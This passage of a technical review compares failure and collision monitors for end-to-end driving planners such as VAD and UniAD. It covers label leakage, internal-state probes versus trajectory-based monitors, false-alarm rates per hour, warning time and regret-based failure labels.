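Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well by detecting that the car is turning. Suppose plans fail on half of 100 turn frames and 2% of 900 straight frames. A monitor that outputs only "turn" or "straight" has an AUROC of 0.84, counting ties as half. But it gives every turn the same score, so it cannot tell dangerous turns from safe ones. At the junction with the oncoming van, it would raise the same alarm whether the planner waited or pulled out.

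When Advani and colleagues looked only at strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every monitor was close to chance. The problem was milder when they counted sideways deviations above 1 metre instead. These deviations occurred on 24.7% of nearly straight paths and 52.5% of strongly curved ones. Across all frames, the plan token scored 0.875, the alternative monitor 0.909 and the combination 0.903, but on strongly curved paths the best monitor scored only about 0.70. BMW's ego-state monitor had a similar weakness with slow driving.

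The command may also give the monitor information that it would not have on the road. Zhai and colleagues explain that researchers using nuScenes usually derive the command from the recording. If the human driver moves more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds, the command is "turn left". A driver who swings out around a parked van can therefore produce a turn command before the manoeuvre begins, whereas a navigation system would have no information about the van.

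VAD uses the same three commands, so this leak probably affected the audit. The leak would have favoured the alternative monitor over the plan token, because VAD combines the command with the plan token only in its final network. The test of incremental value is fairer on this point because both versions of the monitor received the command.

### Map-making with LaneSegNet

The second network in the audit does not plan a path, so neither the ego-state shortcut nor the turning problem applies in the same way. Its maps consist of lane segments (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *LaneSegNet*). Each segment has a centreline, left and right boundaries, a line type for each boundary, such as solid or dashed, and links to the segments that follow it.

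Advani and colleagues measured the error of these maps within 25 metres of the car. They matched each predicted lane to at most one real lane and discarded pairs whose lanes were too far apart. For each remaining pair, they compared the centrelines and both boundaries using the Chamfer distance, which averages how far the points on each line are from the nearest point on the other. They counted a frame as a failure if the average distance over all its pairs was above 0.5 metres. The mean error over the 4,439 validation frames was also 0.50 metres, so the label separates moderately good maps from moderately bad ones.

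A probe on the image features and the grid reached an AUROC of 0.780. A monitor that instead used 167 measurements of the predicted lanes reached 0.825. These measurements included the lanes' confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, whether the lane width stayed consistent, and whether the network had drawn the same lane twice. A bad map often has visible faults, such as a lane that suddenly doubles in width, and a monitor can detect these without knowing where the real lanes are. A more complex network that also took the points of each lane as input did slightly worse, at 0.809.

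Adding the internal features to the 167 measurements gave 0.811. Advani and colleagues checked this result by repeating the training from five random starting points. They also kept the two monitors separate and trained a simple model to combine their scores.

| How they added internal state | Change in AUROC (95% interval) | Change in AP (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One network with all inputs | −0.014 (−0.035 to 0.008) | −0.009 (−0.031 to 0.012) |
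| The same, over five training runs | +0.006 (−0.016 to 0.027) | +0.004 (−0.015 to 0.024) |
| Combining the scores of two monitors | +0.007 (−0.002 to 0.015) | +0.008 (−0.002 to 0.018) |

The change is negative in the first row and positive in the second, so the drop from 0.825 to 0.811 is not evidence that internal state makes a monitor worse. The intervals are also consistent with internal state improving AUROC by up to about 0.03, which is smaller than the difference between the probe and the alternative monitor.

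A gain of the observed size would hardly matter in practice. If an engineer rejected the riskiest 20% of maps, combining the scores would lower the failure rate among the remaining maps from 32.86% to 32.78%. If the engineer rejected 40%, combining the scores would lower it from 23.47% to 22.87%.

The label covers only the accuracy of lanes that the network found. A map that omits a lane or invents one can still pass if its other lanes are accurate, and frames without any matching pair do not count. Internal features might reveal a missing lane better than the output does, since a lane absent from the map has no shape to measure, but the audit did not test this.

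### What the audit did not test

The audit covers two networks and uses deliberately small monitors. Advani and colleagues tried one other way of using VAD's internal state, training a separate network on the alternative monitor's errors, but this gave no clear gain either. They leave open whether a larger monitor, or one that combines the signals in a more complex way, could extract more. All the VAD tests were open-loop, so they cannot show whether a monitor's alarms would prevent crashes.

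For collision monitoring, the most important input the alternative monitor lacked was the predicted trajectories of other road users, which VAD outputs. With these predictions, it might have improved on its weak clearance result of 0.703. The audit therefore does not show how well a monitor could do with all of VAD's outputs. Its results also conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues on collision prediction. Advani and colleagues published their failure labels for 61,432 frames, so other groups can test monitors with more inputs on the same data.

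In October 2026, *SRP* reported simulated-driving results that appear to favour internal state. On the planner VAD, its alarm reached an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.810 for the best of three monitors that read the planner's outputs. The gap was wider on another planner, DriveTransformer, at 0.833 to 0.715.

Much of that gap may come from training on examples of failure. The best output-based monitor for DriveTransformer, which measured how much recent plans and controls had changed, originally scored 0.127 on a measure close to average precision. When the researchers trained a simple model, logistic regression, to turn this kind of signal into a risk score, it reached 0.231. The SRP alarm scored 0.261 with additional training on the type of each failure and 0.224 without it. The researchers did not test whether tokens improve a monitor that already has the planned trajectory, the ego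 state and the command.

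## Collision prediction on four planners: tokens, paths and both

In the VAD audit, the monitor without internal access received the car's planned path but no information about where other road users were going. RiskMonitor, built by Xiong and colleagues, can use both kinds of information to estimate the probability that a planned trajectory will lead to a collision. One version, RiskMonitor-T, reads only the planner's tokens. Another, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the geometry of the planned and predicted trajectories. On UniAD, RiskMonitor-G performed much better than RiskMonitor-T.

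Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor on recorded nuScenes drives with four planners: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. GenAD generates the future paths of the car and other road users together, using a learned model of realistic motion. SparseDrive represents the scene as a set of separate items instead of a dense bird's-eye-view grid.

### Labels from the collision loss

Planners such as UniAD learn partly from a collision loss, a training penalty that is positive if the car's outline, plus a safety margin, overlaps another road user's along the planned path, and zero otherwise. Computing it requires the other road users' true future positions, which are available for a recorded drive but not during live driving.

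RiskMonitor learns to predict this penalty without those positions. Xiong and colleagues train it like a supervised probe, on recorded drives with the planner frozen. They compare each plan with the annotated boxes of the other road users at each future time step and label the plan a failure if the collision loss is positive. Once trained, RiskMonitor needs no annotations and outputs a collision probability for each new plan.

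*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label, which would treat a plan that barely enters the safety margin the same as one that drives straight into a van. The method projects the car along its path at several possible speeds and finds the smallest gap to any recorded road user. A gap above 1 metre counts as safe and one below 0.1 metres as a collision, with a sliding scale in between, so a gap of 0.55 metres falls halfway.

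For UniAD, the RiskMonitor label applies to the plan before the optimiser corrects it. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the optimiser looks for the path τ that minimises

λ₁ · ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ · Σₜ *D*(τₜ, *O*ₜ)

where τ̂ is the network's original plan and *O*ₜ is the set of grid cells that the network predicts will be occupied at time *t*. The first term keeps the path close to the original. The second adds a penalty for each occupied cell near the car, and the penalty falls off with distance along a bell curve. The two weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

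Some plans that RiskMonitor learned to flag would therefore never reach the car's controls. The effect is probably modest, because the optimiser lowered UniAD's collision rate only slightly in Li and colleagues' tests. It could matter more for a trajectory-based monitor, since the optimiser may already correct some of the overlaps that such a monitor detects most easily.

### Tokens, geometry and a plain overlap check

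The number of road users changes from moment to moment, so RiskMonitor-T needs a way to read a variable number of tokens. It uses cross-attention. The network turns the plan token into a query vector *q*, and each road-user token into a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. In the standard form of this operation, road user *i* gets the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. At the junction, training should lead the network to give the oncoming van a large weight and a cyclist behind the car a small one. A few further layers turn the result into a collision probability.

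For each road user, RiskMonitor-G adds a score and the position of the predicted trajectory relative to the car's planned trajectory. A three-second plan has six points, so each predicted trajectory gives 12 relative coordinates. If the van's predicted trajectory meets the plan at three seconds, the last pair of coordinates is close to zero.

Xiong and colleagues compared both versions with a rule that needs no training. The rule places a box around the car at each planned point and a box around each road user at the matching predicted point, then raises an alarm if any two overlap.

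| Monitor on UniAD | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based overlap check | 0.786 | 0.366 |
| RiskMonitor-T (tokens) | 0.824 | 0.360 |
| RiskMonitor-G (tokens and geometry) | 0.903 | 0.618 |

The token monitor had a somewhat higher AUROC than the rule but almost the same average precision, so reporting only AUROC would have made tokens look better than paths. RiskMonitor-G scored much higher than either on both measures.

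The lead of tokens over the rule is small enough to treat with caution. If the test data contained 100 independent collisions, an AUROC near 0.82 would have a standard error of about 0.026. Neighbouring frames often show the same near-collision, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames. But both monitors score the same frames, which makes the difference between them less noisy than either score. Adding geometry gives a much larger gain of 0.079 in AUROC and 0.258 in AP.

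### Why the overlap check runs out

The overlap check is precise, but it gives the same score to every plan without an overlap, and most plans have none.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 plans lead to a collision. The rule flags 25 plans, and 17 of them are among the 30. Its precision is 68%, far above the 3% expected from random alarms. But the other 975 plans include 13 collisions, and the rule provides no way to find them. In this example, the AUROC is 0.78 and the AP is about 0.40, close to the rule's actual results on UniAD.

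An engineer who uses only this rule has to pick at random from the remaining 975 plans to catch one more collision. If a learned score helps order those plans, so that a collision ranks above a harmless plan 75% of the time, the AUROC for all 1,000 plans rises from 0.78 to 0.89, even though the first 25 alarms have not changed.

The gap between boxes is one possible basis for such a ranking. If UniAD predicts that the van will pass half a metre behind the car, the boxes do not touch, so the rule gives the plan the same score as if the van were 50 metres away. Yet a small error in the prediction could mean that the vehicles collide. RiskMonitor-G receives the relative positions, so it can learn that a half-metre gap is riskier than a 50-metre one. It can also learn how the risk depends on the direction of the gap, since predictions may be less accurate along a vehicle's lane than across it.

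An engineer could build some of this into the rule by using the smallest gap as the score, or by enlarging the boxes as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their calibrated ellipses. The plain overlap check's result on UniAD is therefore a lower limit on how well trajectory geometry can predict collisions.

### What the tokens add

Comparing RiskMonitor-T with RiskMonitor-G shows how much geometry adds to tokens. The audit by Advani and colleagues measured how much tokens add to a monitor that already has the car's path and motion. The two gains can differ widely because the signals may contain much of the same information.

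The gain of 0.117 in AUROC over the rule cannot be credited to internal access, because RiskMonitor-G improves on the rule in two ways at once: it adds tokens, and it replaces a yes-or-no check with a learned score based on distances. Isolating the effect of the tokens would require a learned monitor with the same relative positions and road-user scores but no tokens. If that monitor reached an AUROC of 0.90 on UniAD, the tokens would add almost nothing, and if it reached only 0.82, they would add about 0.08. Either result would be compatible with the three rows in the table.

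A comparison like the audit's would settle the matter by removing the tokens from RiskMonitor-G while keeping the geometry, network size and training procedure as similar as possible.

The large gain from geometry is surprising because UniAD computes its predicted paths from road-user tokens. RiskMonitor-T evidently failed to extract information that RiskMonitor-G received directly.

UniAD's design suggests what this may be. According to Hu and colleagues, the network predicts each road user's path as offsets from that user's current position, and it stores the current positions separately from the tokens. The later tokens receive some encoding of position but need not hold it in an easily readable form. RiskMonitor-T would have to recover each road user's position and offsets, recover the planned path from another token, and subtract one path from the other at every step. It would have to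 learn all this from a yes-or-no label and relatively few collisions.

Xu and colleagues drew the same distinction between total and usable information. The planner's decoders have already learned to turn tokens into positions, from an error in metres for every road user at every time step, so a path monitor can use the result. A token monitor might perform as well with far more training data, and it could also be trained on the intermediate task of predicting positions.

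### Collisions with objects the planner missed

Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. Both designs can miss such an object because it has no predicted path and usually no token.

UniAD drops objects whose classification scores are too low. The network begins with 900 candidate tokens, scores each one, and at run time keeps a new object only if its score is above 0.4. Hu and colleagues set a lower threshold of 0.35 for objects that UniAD is already tracking, and it removes one only after its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. A tracked van therefore keeps its token when it briefly disappears behind a lorry.

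UniAD's optimiser has the same weakness. The network builds its occupancy forecast from the features of detected road users and merges them into one map. An undetected van occupies no cells in that map, so it does not cause the optimiser to move the path away.

The size of the blind spot puts a rough limit on any monitor that depends on detected objects. Suppose it ranks every collision with a detected object above every harmless plan, but scores the others no better than chance. If *u* is the share of collisions with undetected objects, its AUROC is

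(1 − *u*) · 1 + *u* · ½ = 1 − *u*/2

or between 0.90 and 0.95 for the four planners. More training on detected objects cannot push it higher.

A real monitor could do slightly better than chance on missed objects. It might learn that planners miss more pedestrians in crowded streets, or that the vehicle ahead tends to brake when someone steps into the road. UniAD's plan token also takes input directly from the bird's-eye-view grid, so it could contain a faint trace, absent from the relative positions, of an object that fell below the detection threshold. This possibility is one of the better reasons to expect internal state to help, and testing it would require reporting collisions with missed objects separately.

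Lowering the detection threshold would give more objects a token and a path, but it would add nonexistent objects and cause more false alarms. The figures of 10.6% to 20.7% also exclude any collision with an object that has no box in nuScenes.

### Driving sequences that were not in the training data

Xiong and colleagues also found that token monitoring generalised less well to driving sequences outside the monitor's training data. This weakness matters more than a high score on familiar sequences, because a car on the road always drives new ones.

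Token-based monitoring probably degrades more in a new place because the numbers in tokens have no fixed meaning outside the planner. One street may produce a recognisable pattern of activations, and if several plans on that street fail, a monitor can learn to recognise the street rather than the danger. A gap of half a metre means the same thing in Boston as in Singapore, so a monitor that reads relative positions does not have to relearn what a near miss looks like. Those positions can still mislead it in a new place, because the planner's predictions may be worse there.

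The problem can stay hidden unless researchers keep whole scenes together when they divide the data, as the audit did.

Training a monitor on the same drives as its planner creates another difficulty. The planner may have fitted those drives closely, so it makes fewer mistakes on them and computes somewhat different tokens than it would on new roads. The monitor then learns to recognize failure from examples that are too easy. Researchers could avoid this by keeping some drives out of the planner's training and using them only for the monitor, but this leaves less data for both.

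### Why tokens did better than in the audit

On VAD, token monitors reached an AUROC of about 0.85 in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The audit's token monitors reached only about 0.70 in predicting whether a plan would pass within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. The results appear to conflict, because both studies used nuScenes and both labels involve a distance of 1 metre.

A simpler baseline in Xiong and colleagues' study, LP-FCN (a loss-prediction network made of fully connected layers), helps locate the difference. It reached 0.770 on VAD and apparently read the same 512-number plan token as the audit's main probe.

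| What the monitor read from VAD | Positive collision loss | Clearance below 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Plan token | 0.770 | 0.705 |
| Road-user tokens with the plan as context | About 0.85 | 0.697 |

If the plan tokens are the same, about 0.065 of the gap comes from differences in the label and training. The rest appears only when the monitors read road-user tokens. These tokens improved the result by about 0.08 in one study and slightly lowered it in the other.

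The two labels differ more than their shared 1-metre distance suggests. Advani and colleagues measured the gap between the outlines of the car and the other road user. If a collision loss instead adds 1 metre to the car's total width and length, as UniAD's training code does with its margin, it leaves only half a metre on each side. Under that convention, a plan that passes a parked car at 0.7 metres fails the audit's label but not the collision-loss label.

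Such plans are common on narrow streets, and many are harmless. The audit's label marked 12.8% of frames as failures, while Li and colleagues measured a collision rate of only 0.67% for one version of VAD. Most of the audit's failures must therefore have been close passes without contact. A gap of 0.9 metres is harder to distinguish from one of 1.1 than a collision is from an empty road, and the two gaps differ little in danger. A narrower zone would contain fewer borderline cases, which would raise the AUROC of almost any monitor. The width of the zone is probably the largest cause of the difference between the studies' results, although neither study tested this.

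The shape of the boxes may also contribute. The audit rotated each box to match the vehicle's heading. A simpler calculation encloses a turned vehicle in an axis-aligned rectangle. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide at 45 degrees, that rectangle is about 4.5 metres on each side and covers more than twice the car's area. A collision loss that uses this calculation registers some contacts that would not occur, mostly when vehicles are turning. A monitor could then score higher by recognising turns, as happened with the audit's heading label.

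Undetected objects are unlikely to explain the difference. Both labels use annotated boxes, so both include collisions or close passes with objects that VAD missed.

The monitors also differed. The audit used only the 32 road-user tokens that VAD had detected most confidently. In a crowded scene, this could exclude the token that matters most, such as that of a nearby pedestrian detected with low confidence. Its probe on the plan token was deliberately small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The audit also trained its monitors on the drives VAD had learned from, which has the disadvantage described above. Each of these choices could have reduced the scores, but the studies provide no way to measure how much.

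Training RiskMonitor-T on the audit's published clearance labels would test this directly. If its AUROC fell to about 0.70, the label would explain the difference in results. If it stayed near 0.85, the audit's probes must have failed to extract usable information from the tokens. Comparing RiskMonitor-G with a geometry-only version on the same frames would also show whether tokens still help when a monitor has every road user's predicted path.

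The definition of a collision can change which planner looks safer. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compared a learned risk score with a count of overlapping boxes. The same two planners ranked safest on both measures, but UniAD ranked above VAD on the learned score and below it on the overlap count. The comparison used only 13 to 15 clips per planner, too few to settle which is safer. The overlap count also missed a contact that the dataset had recorded four seconds into a clip, so even a label based on physical contact depends on how researchers calculate it.

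## False alarms, missed events and warning time

A monitor in a car needs a threshold score at which it raises an alarm. AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including ones that would raise an alarm in half of all frames. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at the threshold a carmaker would use.

Xiong and colleagues scored RiskMonitor-T, the version that reads only tokens, separately on collisions with objects that UniAD had detected and with objects it had missed. The AUROC was almost the same, at 0.827 and 0.831. But when they set the threshold so that 10% of harmless frames raised an alarm, the monitor caught 56.9% of the first group and only 12.5% of the second. The second group had only about 40 frames, so 12.5% is about five frames. Collisions with missed objects rarely scored as low as ordinary driving, but few scored high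 enough to trigger an alarm. The AUROC of 0.831 is well above chance, which suggests that the tokens contained some evidence of danger from objects UniAD had missed.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the failure rate as well as the threshold. Suppose 8% of frames are failures, which is close to the rate in Xiong and colleagues' nuScenes tests, and a monitor catches 70% of them with a false-positive rate of 10%. In 1,000 frames, it would raise 56 correct alarms on the 80 failures and 92 false alarms on the 920 harmless frames, so 38% of its alarms would be correct.

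Now suppose only one frame in 10,000 is a failure. In a million frames, the same monitor raises 70 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones, so about 0.07% of its alarms are correct, even though its AUROC has not changed. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one false alarm per 14,000 harmless frames. At two frames per second, that is one false alarm every two hours.

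### Counting events instead of frames

Frames are a poor unit for counting alarms because neighbouring frames usually show the same situation. Annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and each plan covers three seconds, so one oncoming van can cause failures in six or more consecutive frames.

Xiong and colleagues therefore also counted events. An alarm event is an unbroken run of frames in which the monitor raises an alarm. It is false if no failure frame occurs during the run or in the three seconds after it. A collision episode is an unbroken run of failure frames, and the monitor detects it if an alarm occurs between three seconds before the episode starts and the end of the episode. A monitor that flags two of the van's six failure frames catches a third of them but still detects the episode. A five-second false alarm covers ten frames but counts as one event.

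Counting alarm events understates the false alarms of a monitor that never switches its alarm off. In 20-second scenes, such a monitor would produce only three alarm events per minute and would detect every episode. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a strict threshold and lowering it only until the false-alarm rate was about to exceed a set limit.

The table shows the share of collision episodes detected at three such limits. Each cell gives the shares for RiskMonitor-G (which reads tokens and geometry), RiskMonitor-T and the rule-based overlap check, in that order.

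| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One every minute | One every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7% / 40.9% / 38.7% | 68.8% / 55.9% / 67.7% | 83.9% / 67.7% / 75.1% |
| VAD | 33.6% / 30.6% / 31.3% | 45.5% / 43.3% / 45.5% | 70.9% / 59.0% / 48.1% |
| GenAD | 47.8% / 43.5% / 42.6% | 68.7% / 50.4% / 60.0% | 77.4% / 70.4% / 67.2% |
| SparseDrive | 54.0% / 36.3% / 44.2% | 58.4% / 56.6% / 66.4% | 73.4% / 64.6% / 70.0% |

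Even with a false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G missed about half of the episodes, and on VAD it missed two thirds. It detected 70.9% to 83.9% of episodes only with a false alarm every 30 seconds, which few drivers would tolerate.

The table also shows that the comparison between designs depends on the false-alarm limit. On VAD, RiskMonitor-G had an AUROC of 0.907 and the overlap check 0.716, yet both detected 45.5% of episodes at one false alarm per minute. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, RiskMonitor-G detected far more, because the overlap check had no further plans to flag. Across the 12 combinations of planner and limit, RiskMonitor-G's lead over the overlap check was statistically significant in four, and its lead over RiskMonitor-T was also significant in four.

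In the data behind these results, a new collision episode began in the planners' plans roughly every half minute, partly because the label includes near misses inside a safety margin. Where dangerous plans are much rarer, the same rate of false alarms would mean that very few of the alarms were correct.

### Why 50 minutes is too short

A carmaker might accept one false alarm per hour. The nuScenes validation drives last 50 minutes in total, so a monitor with that rate would raise 0.83 false alarms on average. If false alarms occur independently, it would raise none in 43% of tests of this length. A monitor that averages three false alarms per hour would raise none in about 8% of them.

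An engineer who observes no false alarms in 50 minutes can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3.6 per hour. Three hours of driving without a false alarm would show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one per hour. Estimating a rate of one per hour to within about 20% takes roughly 100 hours, because it requires about 100 false alarms. Each recording would also have to be longer than 20 seconds, because an engineer cannot follow an alarm that continues after the recording ends.

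Setting the threshold is just as difficult. To allow at most one false alarm in 50 minutes, an engineer must set it between the highest and second-highest scores among the harmless events. A single odd moment can then determine how many collisions the monitor appears to catch, so Xiong and colleagues say their open-loop results do not show that the monitor is ready for use.

### Alarms that come too late

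The event counting described above includes alarms raised at the very end of a collision episode, when braking may no longer help. A stricter count would include only alarms raised early enough for the reaction to work.

That moment depends on how the car reacts and how fast it is travelling. Suppose the car at the junction is travelling at 8 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 5.3 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.67 seconds at its current speed, so it must start braking at least 0.67 seconds before it would otherwise enter the van's lane. At 16 metres per second, it must start at least 1.33 seconds before. Any delay in the monitor or the brakes adds to these times.

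Aurandt, Jones and colleagues build a time limit into the monitor in *Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers write a safety rule that covers a period of time and give it a "mitigation trigger deadline", *d*. The monitor must decide whether the car will break the rule no later than *d* time steps after the start of the period. A negative *d* means the decision is due before the period begins.

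In their example, the rule is that no collision may occur during four consecutive time steps. Stopping the car takes four steps, so the monitor must decide four steps before that window begins (*d* = −4). To judge steps 8 to 11, it must decide at step 4, using measurements up to that step and predictions for at most seven more, steps 5 to 11. At step 5 it discards those predictions and uses new ones to judge steps 9 to 12. The monitor waits until the deadline unless the measurements alone already determine the result, because measured positions are usually more accurate than predicted ones. An earlier alarm would leave more time to react but would depend more on prediction.

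The method is "multimodal" because it considers several possible futures, such as the van continuing straight or turning off. In the simplest version, the rule must hold in every predicted future. Engineers can instead require the rule to hold with a minimum probability, such as 95%. The method then multiplies the probabilities for each time step as if they were independent. If the chance of avoiding a collision is 98% at each of four steps, the product is 92% and the monitor raises an alarm. But if one possible turn by the van causes the danger at all four steps, the true chance is still 98%.

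Computing time can also reduce the warning time. Aurandt and colleagues ran the monitor on a small racing car with a simple physics-based predictor, and an onboard computer could handle 20 decisions per second. This predictor was less accurate than the best neural networks, but none of the neural predictors they tried could reach 10 decisions per second on the same computer. The neural predictors needed a desktop graphics processor.

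A monitor that reads internal state also cannot use evidence that the network has not yet computed. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used linear probes to examine what driving models represent about surrounding vehicles, and found that in near-collisions the models attended to the critical vehicle too late. A monitor that depends on the same representations may also warn late, while one that projects the vehicle's measured motion forward does not have to wait for the planner.

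### Warning time depends on the threshold too

*SRP* measured warning time directly in simulated-driving tests. For each route with a failure, it recorded whether an alarm came in the two seconds before the first failure, and how early. It then averaged the warning times over all these failures, counting a missed failure as zero seconds.

On the DriveTransformer planner, the SRP alarm had a clearly higher AUROC than a monitor of changes in recent plans and controls. Which gave better warnings depended on where the researchers had chosen the thresholds.

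| Thresholds chosen on | Monitor | Failures caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test routes | SRP alarm (internal state) | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| The test routes | Changes in plans and controls | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| Separate validation routes | SRP alarm (internal state) | 43.7% | 0.62 s |
| Separate validation routes | Changes in plans and controls | 60.1% | 0.71 s |

The SRP alarm gave a longer average warning than the other monitor when thresholds were chosen on the test routes. On the road, thresholds would have to be chosen in advance. With thresholds chosen that way, the other monitor caught more failures, gave the longer average warning and had a slightly lower false-positive rate (4.3% compared with 5.2%). On UniAD and VAD, the SRP alarm still gave the longer average warning with thresholds chosen in advance.

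The average combines the share of failures caught with the warning time for those failures, which an engineer would want to know separately. Dividing it by the share caught gives an average warning time of about 1.4 seconds for the SRP alarm and 1.2 seconds for the other monitor, counting only the failures each one caught. The SRP alarm warned earlier when it caught a failure, but it missed more failures. These averages are still not enough to choose a monitor for a car that needs 1.3 seconds of warning, because they do not show how many warnings came at least that early.

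### Which prediction errors matter

A monitor can also raise alarms about real errors that have no consequences. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes three scenes in which a self-driving car predicts other vehicles wrongly. In the first, the car expects parked cars to turn, but this doesn't affect its driving. In the second, it expects a stranded truck to move off and collides with it. In the third, it expects nearby cars to change lane and drives inefficiently as a result. A monitor trained to detect large prediction errors could raise an alarm in all three.

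To separate such cases, Nakamura and colleagues use regret, which compares what the car did with the best thing it could have done in hindsight. If *R*(*a*) is the planner's reward for action *a*, given what the other road users actually did, then

regret = max *R*(*a*) − *R*(*â*)

where the maximum is over the available actions and *â* is the action the car took. In the scene with the parked cars, the best action in hindsight is about the same as the one the car chose, so regret is close to zero however wrong the prediction was.

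Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the car changed lane and collided because it had predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate. In another, it swerved aggressively at an intersection to avoid traffic. Regret was 11.4 for the first and 11.7 for the second, although Nakamura and colleagues consider the first decision much worse. They therefore convert rewards to probabilities,

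*P*(*a*) = exp(*R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*R*(*b*))

where the sum covers all candidate actions *b*, and define generalised regret as the highest probability minus the probability of the action taken. This gave 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

After the conversion, the score in both scenes depends almost entirely on how clearly the best action stood out. The reward gap is above 11 in each, so the formula gives the action taken a probability of almost zero, and the scores of 0.56 and 0.34 are nearly equal to the probabilities of the best action. The collision scores higher because one option stood out more clearly there, while the intersection offered several reasonable ones. The score is a sensible way to identify avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't measure harm, and adding more good candidate actions to the list would lower it.

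A monitor cannot use regret to trigger an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing what the other road users went on to do. Regret could instead serve as a failure label for training or testing a monitor. Nakamura and colleagues used it to select training data for the predictor. Fine-tuning on the 23% of the driving data with the highest regret worked about as well as fine-tuning on all of it, which suggests that this portion contained most of the errors that mattered. A safety monitor would need a narrower label, since driving that is merely inefficient also raises regret.

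### Unusual inputs and the cost of rejecting them

Novelty scores also cause needless alarms by flagging unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) introduced three measures that reveal this problem. They compare safety and task performance across the original model, the same model with a monitor, and an ideal model that makes no errors.

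- Safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(original)
- Residual hazard = *S*(ideal) − *S*(with monitor)
- Availability cost = *M*(original) − *M*(with monitor)

The first two add up to the original model's hazard, so they show how much of it the monitor removed. The third measures what was lost by removing it.

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. For single images, all three measures are shares of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images the monitor correctly rejects, residual hazard is the share it accepts although the network was wrong, and availability cost is the share it rejects although the network was right. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last column is calculated from the reported results.

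| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft outside its permitted approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unusual image (brightness, colour, detail) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Unusual internal state | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The monitor for unusual images was hardly better than chance at finding errors, since rejecting images at random would have been correct about 20% of the time. The monitor for unusual internal state did better because it compared the network's activations with those from correct detections only. Together, the three monitors removed about half of the hazard but also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly.

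Corrupted images reversed the ranking. With strong random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The image monitor caught all of these failures, while the internal-state monitor caught only about 6%. But with mild noise, the image monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. The value of a novelty score therefore depends on how often conditions change so much that the network stops working. Advani and colleagues found novelty scores close to useless for VAD's planning failures on ordinary nuScenes drives, possibly because such changes were too rare.

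*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a monitor of a car's perception, and likewise counts unnecessary interventions as lost availability. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor to count the dangerous failures it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes.

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) provides software for this kind of test. The software simulates a vehicle that can switch between an experimental controller and a trusted one, and the user supplies the rule for switching. It records how long each decision takes, the distance to the unsafe region, the time to collision and how much each controller drives. It also counts the switches, so users can spot a rule that keeps handing control back and forth.

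### Splits, thresholds and intervals

All of these measures can mislead if the test data are too similar to the training data. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they split their data, because the images are so alike that a random split would leak information. Driving data can similarly be split by whole scenes or routes. *SRP*, for example, used 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

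The DriveTransformer results show that thresholds need to be fixed before the test, and the rule for choosing them should also be fixed in advance. Advani and colleagues set thresholds for their novelty scores by maximising Youden's *J*, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This rule does not account for how rare failures are. It selects a threshold with 70% detection and 10% false positives (*J* = 0.60) over one with 40% detection and 0.1% false positives (*J* = 0.40). If one frame in 10,000 is a failure, the first threshold raises about 1,000 false alarms over those frames and the second about ten. A limit on false alarms per hour would be closer to what a driver experiences.

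A fixed threshold does not guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms. On new routes in the same simulator, SRP's saved thresholds produced false-positive rates ranging from 2.7% on VAD to 6.4% on DriveTransformer. Testers therefore have to report the observed rate as well as the intended one.

Confidence intervals also have to account for similarity between neighbouring frames. Xiong and colleagues, like Advani and colleagues, therefore resampled whole scenes. They compared two monitors on the same 2,000 samples, so that an unusually hard set of scenes affected both.

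On UniAD, the token monitor scored 3.8 AUROC points higher than the overlap check, but the interval ran from −2.6 to 10.0, so the difference could be due to chance. Adding geometry to the tokens improved the result by 7.9 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 12.4. Xiong and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed when resampling for the event counts, so those intervals leave out uncertainty in the thresholds.

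Results also need to be reported separately for each type of manoeuvre, since a monitor can score well overall just by recognising turns. False alarm rates need the same breakdown. Suppose a car spends a tenth of its time at junctions and all its false alarms occur there. An overall rate of one every two minutes is then one every 12 seconds at junctions, where unnecessary braking could cause a collision.

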